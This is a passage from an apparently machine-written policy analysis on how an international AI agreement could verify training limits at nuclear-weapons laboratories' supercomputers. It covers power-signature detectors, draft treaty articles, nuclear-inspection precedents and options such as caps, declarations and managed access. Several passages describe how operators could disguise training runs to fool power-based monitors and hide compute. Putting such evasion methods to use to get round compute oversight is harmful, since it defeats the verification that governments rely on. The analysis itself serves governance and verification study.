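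Existing tests suggest that a detector could mistake a weapons simulation for AI training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three decision rules on five simulated loads that were not training but had a similar rhythm, including a non-AI program that alternated between high and low power. Every rule classified each of the five as training in at least 97 per cent of traces. A weapons simulation also alternates, because at each time step the chips calculate and then wait for their neighbours' results. If a step took about a second, the building-level detector would probably raise an alarm. The 1 per cent false-alarm rate in the table is for a building that mainly answers users' requests with AI models, so it does not apply to one that mainly runs physics simulations.

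That detector might also miss a small run. In the main tests, the target run used 90 per cent of the AI power behind the meter, and the permitted background included several small training jobs. If CEA-DAM trained a model slowly on a tenth of its machine, the run would look more like the background than the target.

Deliberate disguise makes training harder to detect, but it also slows training or requires more computing. In Gargiulo and Kulp's hardest case, the operator made small updates to a model between long stretches of ordinary use. A classifier that had not been trained on this disguise caught it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, and at least 98 per cent once the researchers added a rule to detect the update itself. The four disguises they tried reduced training speed by 28 to 69 per cent. The best disguise against the building-level detector varied the amount of work in each step. It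 hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute windows, though the detector still caught 87 per cent of such runs within a day. It also nearly doubled the computing needed to reach the same result.

Kimpson's check has a different weakness at a weapons laboratory. It was in alarm 99.8 per cent of the time when run on undeclared non-AI work, as it was designed to be. Inspectors would therefore need to record every weapons code in all its usual forms, and be certain that no AI training was running while they recorded. When ninety seconds of training was added to about half an hour of the recordings used to set the alarm threshold, the check missed the best-hidden training run. Inspectors who may not look at the code have no obvious way to rule out training in their recordings.

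An inspector could also use a machine's electricity consumption to set an upper limit on how much computing took place, without trying to identify the type of work. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that this limit is loose. The energy an operation needs depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage, all of which the operator controls. On Nvidia A100s, the power record could not exclude hidden work equal to 1.16 times the machine's capacity in the worst case, and one deliberately deceptive schedule hid at least 0.41 times its capacity. Over 90 days on EXA1-HE, 41 per cent of the 16-bit capacity is about 8.5 × 10²⁴ operations, as many as in the whole 90-day training run calculated earlier. If the declared work were 64-bit physics, even more could probably be hidden, because 16-bit operations use much less energy each. Letting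 the inspector re-run the declared work, along with other restrictions, reduced the fraction to 0.059, but a weapons laboratory could hardly agree to those conditions.

### When the weapons programme trains AI itself

Even perfect detection of AI training would not settle whether a laboratory had broken an agreement, because weapons laboratories have lawful reasons to train AI models. CEA-DAM, for example, expects EXA1-HE to meet the Simulation programme's "HPC and AI needs", according to Digitalisation World's *CEA and Eviden launch Phase 2 of the EXA1 Supercomputer Program*.

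The best-known use of AI in physics simulation is the surrogate, a fast neural-network approximation like those in VNIIEF's Logos. Suppose a code must calculate how a hot material absorbs radiation in millions of cells at every time step. The laboratory first runs the slow calculation many times with different temperatures and densities. It then trains a network to predict the results, and the simulation uses the network instead of the slow calculation. A sensor would detect real AI training while the network was being trained, then a physics run with short bursts of AI computation.

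The size of a training run distinguishes surrogates from large language models quite well. Training a surrogate with 100 million parameters on 10 billion examples takes about 6 × 10¹⁸ operations, using the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per example. EXA1-HE could do that in about eleven seconds at 20 per cent of its peak. A much larger physics model, with 10 billion parameters and a trillion training examples, would take 6 × 10²² operations, or about 31 hours at the same rate. The 90-day language-model run is still nearly 140 times larger. A limit of, say, 10²⁴ operations would allow both physics models, while the language model would exceed it after about eleven days of training on the whole machine at 40 per cent of peak.

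A laboratory could stay under the limit by adapting an existing model. Fine-tuning Kimi K2.5 on 10 billion tokens would take far less computing than training the ambitious physics model, but it could give the laboratory a much more capable general system. An inspector who measured only the amount of computing would have to permit both.

A size limit also needs a running total, or the operator can split a large run into small ones. The total would have to exclude physics simulations, which is easy while they use 64-bit arithmetic. Once they run on the low-precision units, a busy laboratory could pass 10²⁴ low-precision operations in a couple of weeks without training anything.

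### What the measurements could give away

Rahman and Tajdari describe their chip readings as privacy-preserving because software can collect them without seeing a model or its data. A company might well accept that, but a weapons laboratory also has to protect the pattern of its work. Memory use roughly shows how many cells the model of a warhead has, and so how finely the laboratory can calculate. A detailed power record could show how long each time step takes and, because the equations change, when the calculation moves from the chemical explosion to fission and fusion. Over months, the records would show when designers were busiest, perhaps because they had found a fault in a warhead.

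The AI models may also be secret. A surrogate model trained on the behaviour of plutonium, for example, would be worth stealing. Gargiulo and Kulp cite attacks that recovered the structure of neural networks, and even their parameters, from a chip's physical emissions.

Slower sensors reduce the risk of exposing secrets, and the host could insist on them. When Gargiulo and Kulp cut their sampling rate by a factor of 256, accuracy fell only from 97 to 95 per cent. But most of the signal is at low frequencies, so a slower sensor might still record some of the sensitive detail.

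Some hosts consider even basic facts about their computers too sensitive to share. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* warns that a computer's location or capacity can reveal other strategic information. Britain has not published Valiant's speed, which an inspector would learn by counting the chips.

### Two attempts to build a yes-or-no machine

Nuclear inspectors faced a similar problem in the 1990s. They wanted to confirm that a sealed container held plutonium from a weapon without learning how the weapon worked. In September 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, a plan for the agency to monitor weapons material the two governments no longer wanted. Viktor Mikhailov launched it for Russia, four months before he announced the purchase of the American supercomputers.

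The partners' solution was an information barrier, which works like this:

1. The host places the closed container between radiation detectors.
2. One detector measures gamma rays, which show the proportions of the different forms of plutonium. Another counts neutrons, which, together with those proportions, give the mass.
3. A computer inside a shielded cabinet compares the results with limits that both sides have agreed in advance.
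4. The inspector sees only a green or red light. The device does not keep the measurements, and it shuts down if anyone opens the cabinet.

Both countries built working devices. American laboratories demonstrated one to Russian visitors at Los Alamos in 2000, and VNIIEF, the laboratory at Sarov, demonstrated its own in 2009.

By then the initiative had ended. In 2002 the three partners declared their preparatory work complete. They had drafted a model agreement, but neither government signed one with the agency. The partners had not settled how much material to submit or who would pay for inspections, and the new governments in Washington and Moscow were less interested than their predecessors.

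Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007, with AWE and several Norwegian institutes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids Britain to help a country without nuclear weapons to acquire them, so it had to keep warhead secrets from Norway. In a 2009 exercise in Norway, Norwegians played the nuclear power, British experts played the inspectors, and a radioactive cobalt source stood in for the warhead's material. The partners held a second exercise in Britain in 2010. They also designed an information barrier from simple parts that both could examine. It used gamma rays to check for weapons-grade plutonium and showed the result as a light.

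The UK-Norway Initiative showed that a country without nuclear weapons can help design and take part in an inspection of classified objects. Its device never entered routine use because no treaty required anyone to dismantle warheads under inspection. The device could prove that the container held the right kind of plutonium, but not that it held a warhead. Work on these problems continued in a wider partnership with Sweden and the United States.

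Both projects ran into a problem of trust that also arises with computers. The host must be certain that the device leaks nothing, and the inspector must be certain that the host has not rigged it to show green. One remedy is to build several identical copies and let the inspector pick some at random to take apart. But the inspector cannot take home a copy that has measured a real warhead, because it might still hold secrets.

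An information barrier for a supercomputer would take readings from power and network sensors, run an agreed classifier inside the box and show whether the machine had trained a model above an agreed size. It would be harder to build than the nuclear version, partly because a host can change how a program behaves but can't change the radiation that plutonium emits. The computer would also need monitoring all year, while checking a container takes perhaps an hour. The agreed size would have to stay fixed, because an inspector who could keep changing it could use each answer to narrow down the model's actual size. Twenty yes-or-no answers are enough to fix a number to one part in a million. False alarms would also be harder to resolve. A host can put a container back in front of the detectors, but after a false alarm about a computation it may have to choose between showing its code and looking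 guilty.

Baker (2023) is more optimistic, arguing in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that with enough preparation, the secrecy problems of AI inspections would be no worse than those that nuclear treaties overcame. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapons bases were, and the strongest inspection systems have no known major failures. But those systems mostly track missiles, civil nuclear material and test explosions. The two initiatives that tried to measure classified objects are closer precedents for inspecting a weapons computer, and both stopped at the demonstration stage.

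### Taps, recomputation and sealed chips

More recent proposals rely less on guessing what a program is from its power draw. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, assumes that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work. It still concludes that states could verify rules for data centres after about five years of serious effort, though not today. One of its schemes combines special monitoring hardware in data centres with a separate data centre, checked by both sides, that can run private computations.

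A network tap is a device on the cables between nodes that records the data passing through them. The least intrusive version only counts bytes, which might be enough to tell a training run from a simple fluid simulation. A stronger version stores a digital fingerprint of the data, so that the host can't later change its account of what the machine did. But in a weapons simulation the data describe a warhead as it explodes, so laboratories are unlikely to give a foreign-built device access to them. If the laboratory built the tap itself, the inspector would have to take copies apart to check it, as with the nuclear devices. At CEA-DAM the tap would also have to fit Bull's own network, so its designers would need help from Bull, which the French state owns.

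Recomputation uses those fingerprints. The inspector picks a short stretch of past work at random, and the host sends the program and data for it to a neutral facility. Trusted computers there repeat the work and check whether the result matches the fingerprint. The inspector learns only whether they match and whether the work was of a permitted kind. This could work well for a commercial AI company, and perhaps for a laboratory's unclassified models. For warhead calculations, it would mean sending the code and the design out of the country, or at least out of the laboratory's control. Britain might accept an American weapons laboratory as the checker, since the two countries already share warhead information, but Russia would have no reason to believe the result.

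The neutral facility could instead be a small sealed room inside the weapons laboratory, with computers that both sides examine before use and that never leave afterwards. The secrets would stay inside the laboratory, but the inspector would have to trust equipment kept for years at the other side's most heavily guarded site.

Sealed hardware would put the monitoring inside the chip or in a tamper-proof case around it. The chip would keep a signed record of its work, and might even be designed not to take part in a large training run without a licence. Rahman and Tajdari's method depends on something like this, because a host that controls the software can otherwise send the inspector false readings. The UN's advisers note that recent chips can already run code that two parties have agreed on while keeping each side's data private, but probably not against every attack a state could mount.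 Some experts they consulted expected stronger versions that rival states could rely on to be in large-scale production within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while others thought this impossible.

Sealed chips would fit into a classified site more easily than a tap, since the laboratory has to buy chips anyway. But nearly all suitable chips are American designs. Russia would suspect a hidden channel to Washington or a way to switch the machine off, and India might too. Even France began designing its own weapons computers so that nobody else could restrict their use. The chips already in EXA1-HE would need extra devices around them; otherwise, the inspectors would have to wait for the next machine.

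Checking the hardware is much easier. An inspector can confirm that a computer contains no accelerators without knowing anything about its programs, and for a machine like EXA1-HF that might be enough. Harack and colleagues recommend keeping AI equipment away from sensitive sites where possible. Separating them was simple when physics and AI used different chips, but at CEA-DAM the accelerators that simulate warheads could also train an AI model.

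## How would a multilateral AI agreement treat these computers?

No international agreement limits AI development yet. The two most detailed published drafts would cover France's EXA1-HE and probably most of the other laboratories' current machines. Neither draft exempts military computers. Both allow different checks at sensitive sites but leave the details, which are the hard part, to later negotiation.

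### What governments were discussing in late 2026

Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety in September 2026. *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety* (Garekar, 2026) reports that he thought it was too late to ask for a safety pause and wanted institutions that could set safeguards and standards.

The same week, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI, which the White House calls "super intelligence", and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The official statements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) commit them only to "exchange views on risks and benefits". Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said the talks would also cover good practice in testing advanced models, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*. After Presidents Trump and Xi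 met in China in November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, no written statement from the meeting included this. Even a written version of that agreement wouldn't restrict what a laboratory may train.

The UN and Barbados then held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to begin talks on a shared framework for managing AI risks, dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports. He wanted the framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The summit was meant to produce principles that states could adapt to their own systems, not a treaty or binding rules (Mediafax's *„Omenirea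 trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”*). Talks on a binding treaty on autonomous weapons had also suffered a recent setback, according to Goldberg's *The Evolution of AI Diplomacy at the UN*.

None of these proposals appears to mention weapons laboratories. The drafts that come closest to the subject are the work of private researchers.

### What the two fullest drafts require

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) published a complete treaty text with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that considers superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at every mental task) likely to cause human extinction. They concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such an agreement. A closely related text, *A Tentative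 Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft's writers say they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

The two texts share most of their numbers and differ mainly in who would be in charge.

| Subject | Scher and colleagues | *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* |
|---|---|---|
| Machines covered (Article II) | over 16 H100-equivalents | the same |
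| Banned training (Article IV) | over 10²⁴ FLOP, or over 10²³ for further training of an existing model | the same |
| Monitored training (Article IV) | over 10²² FLOP; American and Chinese inspectors on site must approve in writing | over 10²² FLOP; a new agency reviews it, and 30 days' silence counts as approval |
| Governing council (Article III) | initially the United States and China, by consensus | 15 states, including the five permanent members of the UN Security Council |
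| Sensitive sites (Article VII.5) | possibly more automated monitoring and less access for foreign inspectors | checks that take account of national security |
| Challenge inspections (Article X) | both council members must agree | a majority of the council must agree |

Every covered machine would have to be housed in a declared facility (Article V). Within 120 days, each state would submit a register of its chips, listing their location, type, quantity, serial numbers and connections, and update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would monitor the chips continuously (Article VII). If inspectors could not be sure what a machine was doing, its owner would have to switch it off (Article VII.3).

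A weapons laboratory would find that last rule very hard to accept, because inspectors can't yet reliably tell warhead simulation from AI training without learning secrets. Read strictly, the rule could shut down EXA1-HE even if CEA-DAM had never trained a language model.

In their commentary, Scher and colleagues acknowledge that armed forces and intelligence agencies may not want any monitoring of their data centres. They still think someone must verify that these centres are not doing dangerous AI work, and they expect the American and Chinese council members to work out a method with the owners. They also warn that lighter checks for some sites could damage the agreement if other states consider the difference unfair.

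The training limits would matter even for EXA1-HE. At the rate estimated earlier, 40 per cent of its peak speed, the machine would pass them as follows:

- 10²² FLOP, where monitoring begins, in about two and a half hours
- 10²³ FLOP, the limit for further training of an existing model, in about 26 hours
- 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit for new models, in about 11 days
- 10²⁵ FLOP, the notification threshold in the EU's AI Act, in about 109 days

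A laboratory could still adapt an open-weight model quite freely. Training Kimi K2.5 on 50 billion tokens, perhaps 75 million pages, takes just under 10²² operations, so CEA-DAM would not have to report it. A large surrogate model for physics would face stricter requirements. The ambitious example in the previous section needed 6 × 10²² operations, so France would have to submit its code and give supervised access to its training data. If the data described plutonium under compression, France would be very unlikely to show them to American and Chinese inspectors. Article IV.4 allows exceptions for activities that the agency's head considers safe, and France would probably insist on one for physics models before signing.

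### Which machines would be covered

Article II of the drafts defines a covered chip cluster as a set of AI chips, or a networked cluster, with a capacity above 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count together if they are in the same place, are connected by fast enough links or work on the same job. The examples end with "every supercomputer", but the drafts don't define that term, so the example doesn't settle whether these computers are covered.

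The definition of capacity can change the result. The drafts define it as a chip's speed in teraflops multiplied by the length of its numbers in bits, so an H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. Computing with longer numbers therefore counts for more than it would in a measure based only on AI speed. Vulcan's 7 petaflops in double precision score 7,000 × 64 = 448,000, or about 28 H100-equivalents, although Vulcan could match at most 14 H100s for AI.

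| Machine | By AI speed | By the drafts' formula | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXA1-HE | about 2,700 | about 2,700 | yes |
| EXA1-HF | about 70 | 130 to 145 | yes |
| CEA's shared defence centre | about 60 | about 70 | yes |
| AWE's Vulcan | at most 14 | at least 28 | yes, by the formula |
| AWE's Valiant | unknown | probably over 16 | very probably |
| Sarov's 2011 machine | about 2 | about 4 | only as a "supercomputer" |
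| Current machines at Sarov and Snezhinsk | unknown | unknown | cannot be judged |
| BARC's Atulya | 4 to 33 | 8 to 33 | depends on its chips |

This formula covers any machine with a double-precision peak above about 4 petaflops, whatever its chips. The judgement that Valiant is covered is an inference, since a slower computer could hardly be among the most powerful in Britain. Sarov and Snezhinsk have probably passed 4 petaflops too, but no published figure shows it.

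A laboratory could also keep two servers with a total of 16 H100s outside the agreement if it housed them away from its other computers, because 16 H100s is at the limit, not above it. The two servers can run Kimi K2.5 for several hundred people.

### Full exemption

The simplest approach is to exempt nuclear-weapons work, as the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention do with their defence exclusions. All four governments would keep their secrets, and negotiators could sign sooner. The United States would probably have the most exempt hardware, since its El Capitan has about 16 times the AI capacity of EXA1-HE.

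Supporters can argue that the exempt machines are too small to matter. EXA1-HE has about 0.25% of Colossus 2's capacity and would need 15 years to match Grok 4's training compute.

This argument compares the laboratory with companies that face no limits, but an agreement would limit everyone else. If no company could train a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations, a year's run on EXA1-HE could use 34 times the limit, and a second-rank machine would become one of the few able to train a large new model. The argument is much stronger under a looser agreement, because EXA1-HE would need three years to reach a limit of 10²⁶ and thirty to reach 10²⁷. Whether an exemption is harmless today therefore depends mainly on where negotiators set the limit.

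An exempt site can also become more capable. An exaflop successor built from current AMD accelerators would have some 32,000 H100-equivalents and pass 10²⁴ operations in less than a day. Better training methods would also make existing chips more useful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, training that takes 10²⁴ operations now would take about 1.1 × 10²³ in two years. On the most generous assumption about its chips, Atulya could then do that training in about 100 days, when it would now need more than two years. The drafts would ban research into better training methods to slow this progress, but an exempt laboratory could presumably continue it in secret.

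Outsiders might notice physical growth at these sites. Scher and colleagues say intelligence services can probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. The chips in an exaflop machine of this kind would draw roughly 18 megawatts, more than AWE's main sites now use in total, so it would be hard to hide at Aldermaston. It would be easier to hide at Bruyères-le-Châtel, because CEA has already added 24 megawatts there for the civilian machine Alice Recoque.

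If an agreement exempted everything on a military site, France could claim the exemption for Alice Recoque, since CEA places the civilian computing centre on the site of the military one. India took a similar approach in its 2006 separation plan, which kept even civil facilities at BARC closed to inspectors. An exemption for particular machines and purposes would be narrower, but someone would have to check how the machines were used.

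### Declaration without inspection

Under this treatment, a laboratory would report its chips but not admit inspectors. Scher and colleagues propose a similar arrangement for an early stage of their plan, when the United States and China would exchange confidential annual reports covering their most consequential AI systems and the location and capacity of their data centres.

France would have the least to disclose because it has already published EXA1's node counts and chip types. Britain would have to reveal Valiant's size to its treaty partners, and Russia would have to replace "petaflop class" with a number. In return, each government would have a baseline for noticing growth in the others' computers.

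International nuclear safeguards contain a partial precedent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty bars most of its members from building nuclear weapons but not nuclear-powered submarines. Paragraph 14 of the standard safeguards agreement therefore lets these states withdraw nuclear material from inspection for a permitted military use, such as a naval reactor. The state must promise not to make weapons with the material. It tells the IAEA the material's total quantity and composition, and inspections resume when the material returns to peaceful use. The agency has no right to classified information about the military activity.

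An AI agreement could copy most of this arrangement for submarine fuel. France would declare that 2,688 accelerators were simulating warheads, promise not to train large models on them, and return them to ordinary monitoring when it retired the machine. But the analogy fails because chips are so easy to switch between uses. Fuel inside a submarine's reactor can't be in a bomb at the same time, and a state that diverted some would risk a shortfall when it returned the fuel. An accelerator can simulate a warhead and train a model on the same day, and it would look no different when it was returned years later. By then, the trained model could be on a portable drive elsewhere.

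No state appears to have completed an arrangement under the naval rule, though Australia and Brazil have discussed one with the agency. The rule was written for countries without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't apply to France, Britain, Russia or India.

A declaration may be false or incomplete. CEA's public page on its shared defence centre omits all 192 accelerators, apparently without intent to deceive. Supply records would provide some check because few companies make advanced AI chips. Scher and colleagues expect that even classified government programmes bought their chips through channels that investigators can trace. This is probably true of France, Britain and India, but it is least likely to be true of Russia, which depends on smuggled chips and never accounted for the seventeenth IBM computer at Sarov.

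### A cap on AI chips

A cap would limit how many H100-equivalents each laboratory may own, whatever it does with them. Inspectors could compare sales records with the register and, if the host agreed, count the chips, without having to identify the programs the laboratory runs.

The difficulty is choosing the size of the cap. It would have to be about 80 H100-equivalents to keep a laboratory from reaching 10²⁴ operations within a year at 40 per cent of peak speed. That would leave CEA-DAM with 3 per cent of its accelerators. France would find a cap at today's level of about 2,700 much easier to accept, but it would only stop growth.

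Capping each laboratory at its present capacity would favor France most and India least. India would certainly object to a rule that locked in a lead of at least eighty to one. A common cap of, say, 3,000 would treat everyone alike but would let India's BARC expand enormously.

Weapons laboratories could object that a cap on AI also limits physics, because new accelerators improve mainly in AI speed. If CEA-DAM replaced EXA1-HE with current AMD chips and stayed at 2,700 H100-equivalents, it could buy fewer than 1,100 chips. Their double-precision peak would be about 85 petaflops, less than half the current peak. Buying ordinary processors would not fully avoid the problem, because the drafts' formula counts an exaflop of double-precision arithmetic as at least 4,000 H100-equivalents on any chip.

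Negotiators could count only low-precision speed, which would let laboratories buy as much 64-bit computing capacity as they wanted. They could also use Article VII.4, which lets inspectors restrict the precision at which chips operate. A chip locked to 64-bit arithmetic would be nearly useless for large-scale AI training but still good for traditional simulation. This approach could work well if such a lock existed and both sides trusted it. But the lock would also stop laboratories from using surrogates and the newer physics codes that rely on low-precision units.

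### Managed access

Managed access comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997 and which all four countries have joined. Any member can demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member's territory, including a weapons laboratory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's executive council vote to stop it. The host cannot refuse, but it can negotiate what inspectors see. It may remove papers, cover equipment, limit chemical tests to checking whether banned substances are present, and have inspectors choose a sample of buildings instead of entering them all. If it withholds full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion in another way.

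Sampling would transfer well to computers. Suppose France declared four accelerators in each of EXA1-HE's 672 nodes but had hidden extra ones in a tenth of the nodes. Inspectors who opened 30 nodes of their choice, with every screen off, would have about a 96 per cent chance (1 − 0.9³⁰) of finding at least one altered node. They could also confirm serial numbers and how the nodes are connected, and would learn nothing about warheads.

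States without weapons laboratories would benefit because no site would be off limits, and the United States and China would benefit because they could check registers they might not trust. India might accept this treatment more readily than most states, because it has long rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as discriminatory but joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, which applies the same rules to all members.

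The analogy with chemical inspections fails for the computers themselves. The chemical convention lets a host cover its computers and log them off. Chemical inspectors can accept that because they are looking for substances, which may leave traces in pipes and soil long after production stops. For an AI inspector, the computer is the evidence, and a finished training run leaves only files and job records, which the host can delete or alter. The drafts would give inspectors access within 24 hours, far sooner than the chemical convention's limit of 108 hours after they arrive in the country, but an operator can stop a run in seconds.

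Managed access could therefore verify what hardware a laboratory has much better than how that hardware has been used. Continuous monitoring would verify use if anyone could build an information barrier that both sides trusted. Until then, a weapons laboratory might accept the visits and refuse the monitoring.

The political record of challenge inspections is also discouraging. No state is publicly known to have used the ones allowed by the Chemical Weapons Convention, perhaps because accusing another state is politically risky and a failed accusation is embarrassing. Scher and colleagues' proposal would make such inspections harder to start, because the United States and China would both have to agree. Each could block inspections of its own laboratories, and probably those of friendly states. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* would let a majority of 15 states order an inspection,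 but both proposals let the inspected state reject individual inspectors.

### Moving the AI chips out

Both drafts ask states to avoid keeping AI chips alongside other computers, because mixed sites are harder to check (Article V.1). A stricter rule would ban accelerators from weapons sites, so laboratories would keep machines built from ordinary processors and do their AI work in monitored data centres elsewhere.

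Scher and colleagues point to START I, the 1991 nuclear arms treaty, which kept long-range missiles away from space-launch sites so that inspectors would not confuse missiles with space rockets. Those are separate objects, whereas the same accelerators at CEA-DAM handle both warhead simulation and AI. They provide more than four-fifths of EXA1's double-precision peak, so moving them out would remove most of France's warhead simulation capacity, and no civilian data centre could accept the classified data.

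Inspectors would benefit most, because checking for accelerators is much easier than working out what they are doing. Britain's AWE could comply easily if Valiant has no accelerators, and so could India's BARC if Atulya has few. France would bear nearly all the known burden.

An agreement to ban accelerators might reduce that burden by letting EXA1-HE run until its normal retirement and applying only to its successor. But laboratories are moving toward accelerators, as Los Alamos is with its next classified machine. The ban would also need a limit on speed, because a processor-only machine as fast as China's LineShine has considerable AI capacity.

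### What the four governments have said

None of the four countries appears to have said publicly whether an AI agreement should cover weapons laboratories' computers. Their statements on related questions give some idea of how they might negotiate.

France is the most willing to discuss shared rules. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, President Macron said that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the Paris Call for AI Security. He argued that companies should have to accept its principles to gain market access, according to dpa-AFX. That would put pressure on companies but not on a weapons laboratory, which has no AI product to sell. France was also among the 42 states that said in 2025 they were ready to negotiate on autonomous weapons.

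Britain hosted the first global AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In February 2025 it declined to sign the closing statement of the Paris AI summit, partly because it thought the text did not adequately address national security. Britain, France and the United States promised in 2022 to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but that promise does not restrict the use of AI to design them.

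Russia has been the most hostile to new rules. In December 2024, Russia and North Korea cast the only votes against a UN General Assembly resolution on military AI. Russia argues that existing international law is enough. It wants to keep discussion of autonomous weapons in a Geneva forum that decides by consensus, where it can block any result.

India signed the Bletchley declaration and supports international cooperation on civilian AI, but it opposes binding limits on military uses, which it considers premature. In December 2023 it voted with Russia against the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons.

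Judging from these records, France and Britain would probably accept a confidential declaration if the other nuclear powers made one too. Russia and India would probably first ask for a full exemption. All of this is inference, and a government that came to fear AI itself might change its mind quickly.

### Why a rule based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty would split India from the others

Negotiators might want to give special treatment to the "nuclear-weapon states", which the Non-Proliferation Treaty defines as countries that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. France, Britain and Russia qualify, but India does not because it first tested in 1974. It could join the treaty only by giving up its nuclear weapons.

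An exemption that covered only the nuclear-weapon states recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would spare EXA1, Valiant and the Russian machines from inspection but not BARC, which probably has the least AI capacity of any laboratory with recent figures. India would almost certainly refuse such a rule, for the same reason it has stayed out of the treaty.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* has a milder version of the same problem. It gives five council seats to the UN Security Council's permanent members, which are also the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. India would have to be elected to one of the other ten seats, which have two-year terms.

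If the special category were defined by activity, any state, including India, could register a site where it works on warheads and receive the lighter checks. But North Korea and Pakistan could claim the same treatment, and governments that refuse to recognise them as nuclear powers would object. Israel, which neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons, could not register a site without giving up that policy. A rule based only on the number and type of chips would avoid the question of which states count as nuclear powers. It would also give those powers no special treatment, which India would like but France, Britain and Russia might not.

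### What Washington and Beijing could impose

A treaty between the United States and China would not legally bind France, Britain, Russia or India without their consent, but the two could still put pressure on them through the supply of chips. Under Article VI, members would normally refuse to sell AI chips or the equipment for making them to countries outside the agreement. Sales of chips between members would normally go ahead, but sales of chip-making equipment would need approval based on the risk that the buyer would divert it or leave the agreement.

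France, Britain and India depend on American chip designs, so Washington could block their next machines by refusing to supply them, much as it blocked a French computer purchase in 1965. Britain would find American pressure hardest to resist, because it also relies on American help with its warheads and missiles. Russia is already under an American embargo, so China's position would matter more there. If China stopped selling chips to Russia and acted against smugglers, the Russian laboratories would have few suppliers left.

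Refusing new chips would do nothing about those already installed. EXA1-HE could keep performing 10²⁴ operations every 11 days until it wore out. Article XII allows members to respond to prohibited work with sabotage and, as a last resort, military force, even against countries outside the agreement. That threat is hardly credible against a warhead laboratory, because the country that owns it could take a strike as an attack on its nuclear deterrent. No American or Chinese leader would lightly run that risk over a few thousand accelerators.

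The United States and China would also have to decide what to do about their own weapons laboratories. If the United States exempted El Capitan, it could hardly ask France to open EXA1-HE, and China would want the same exemption for its warhead designers. If both countries accepted declarations and chip counts at their laboratories, the smaller nuclear powers would lose their best excuse for refusing. Neither outcome seems close, since President Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA.
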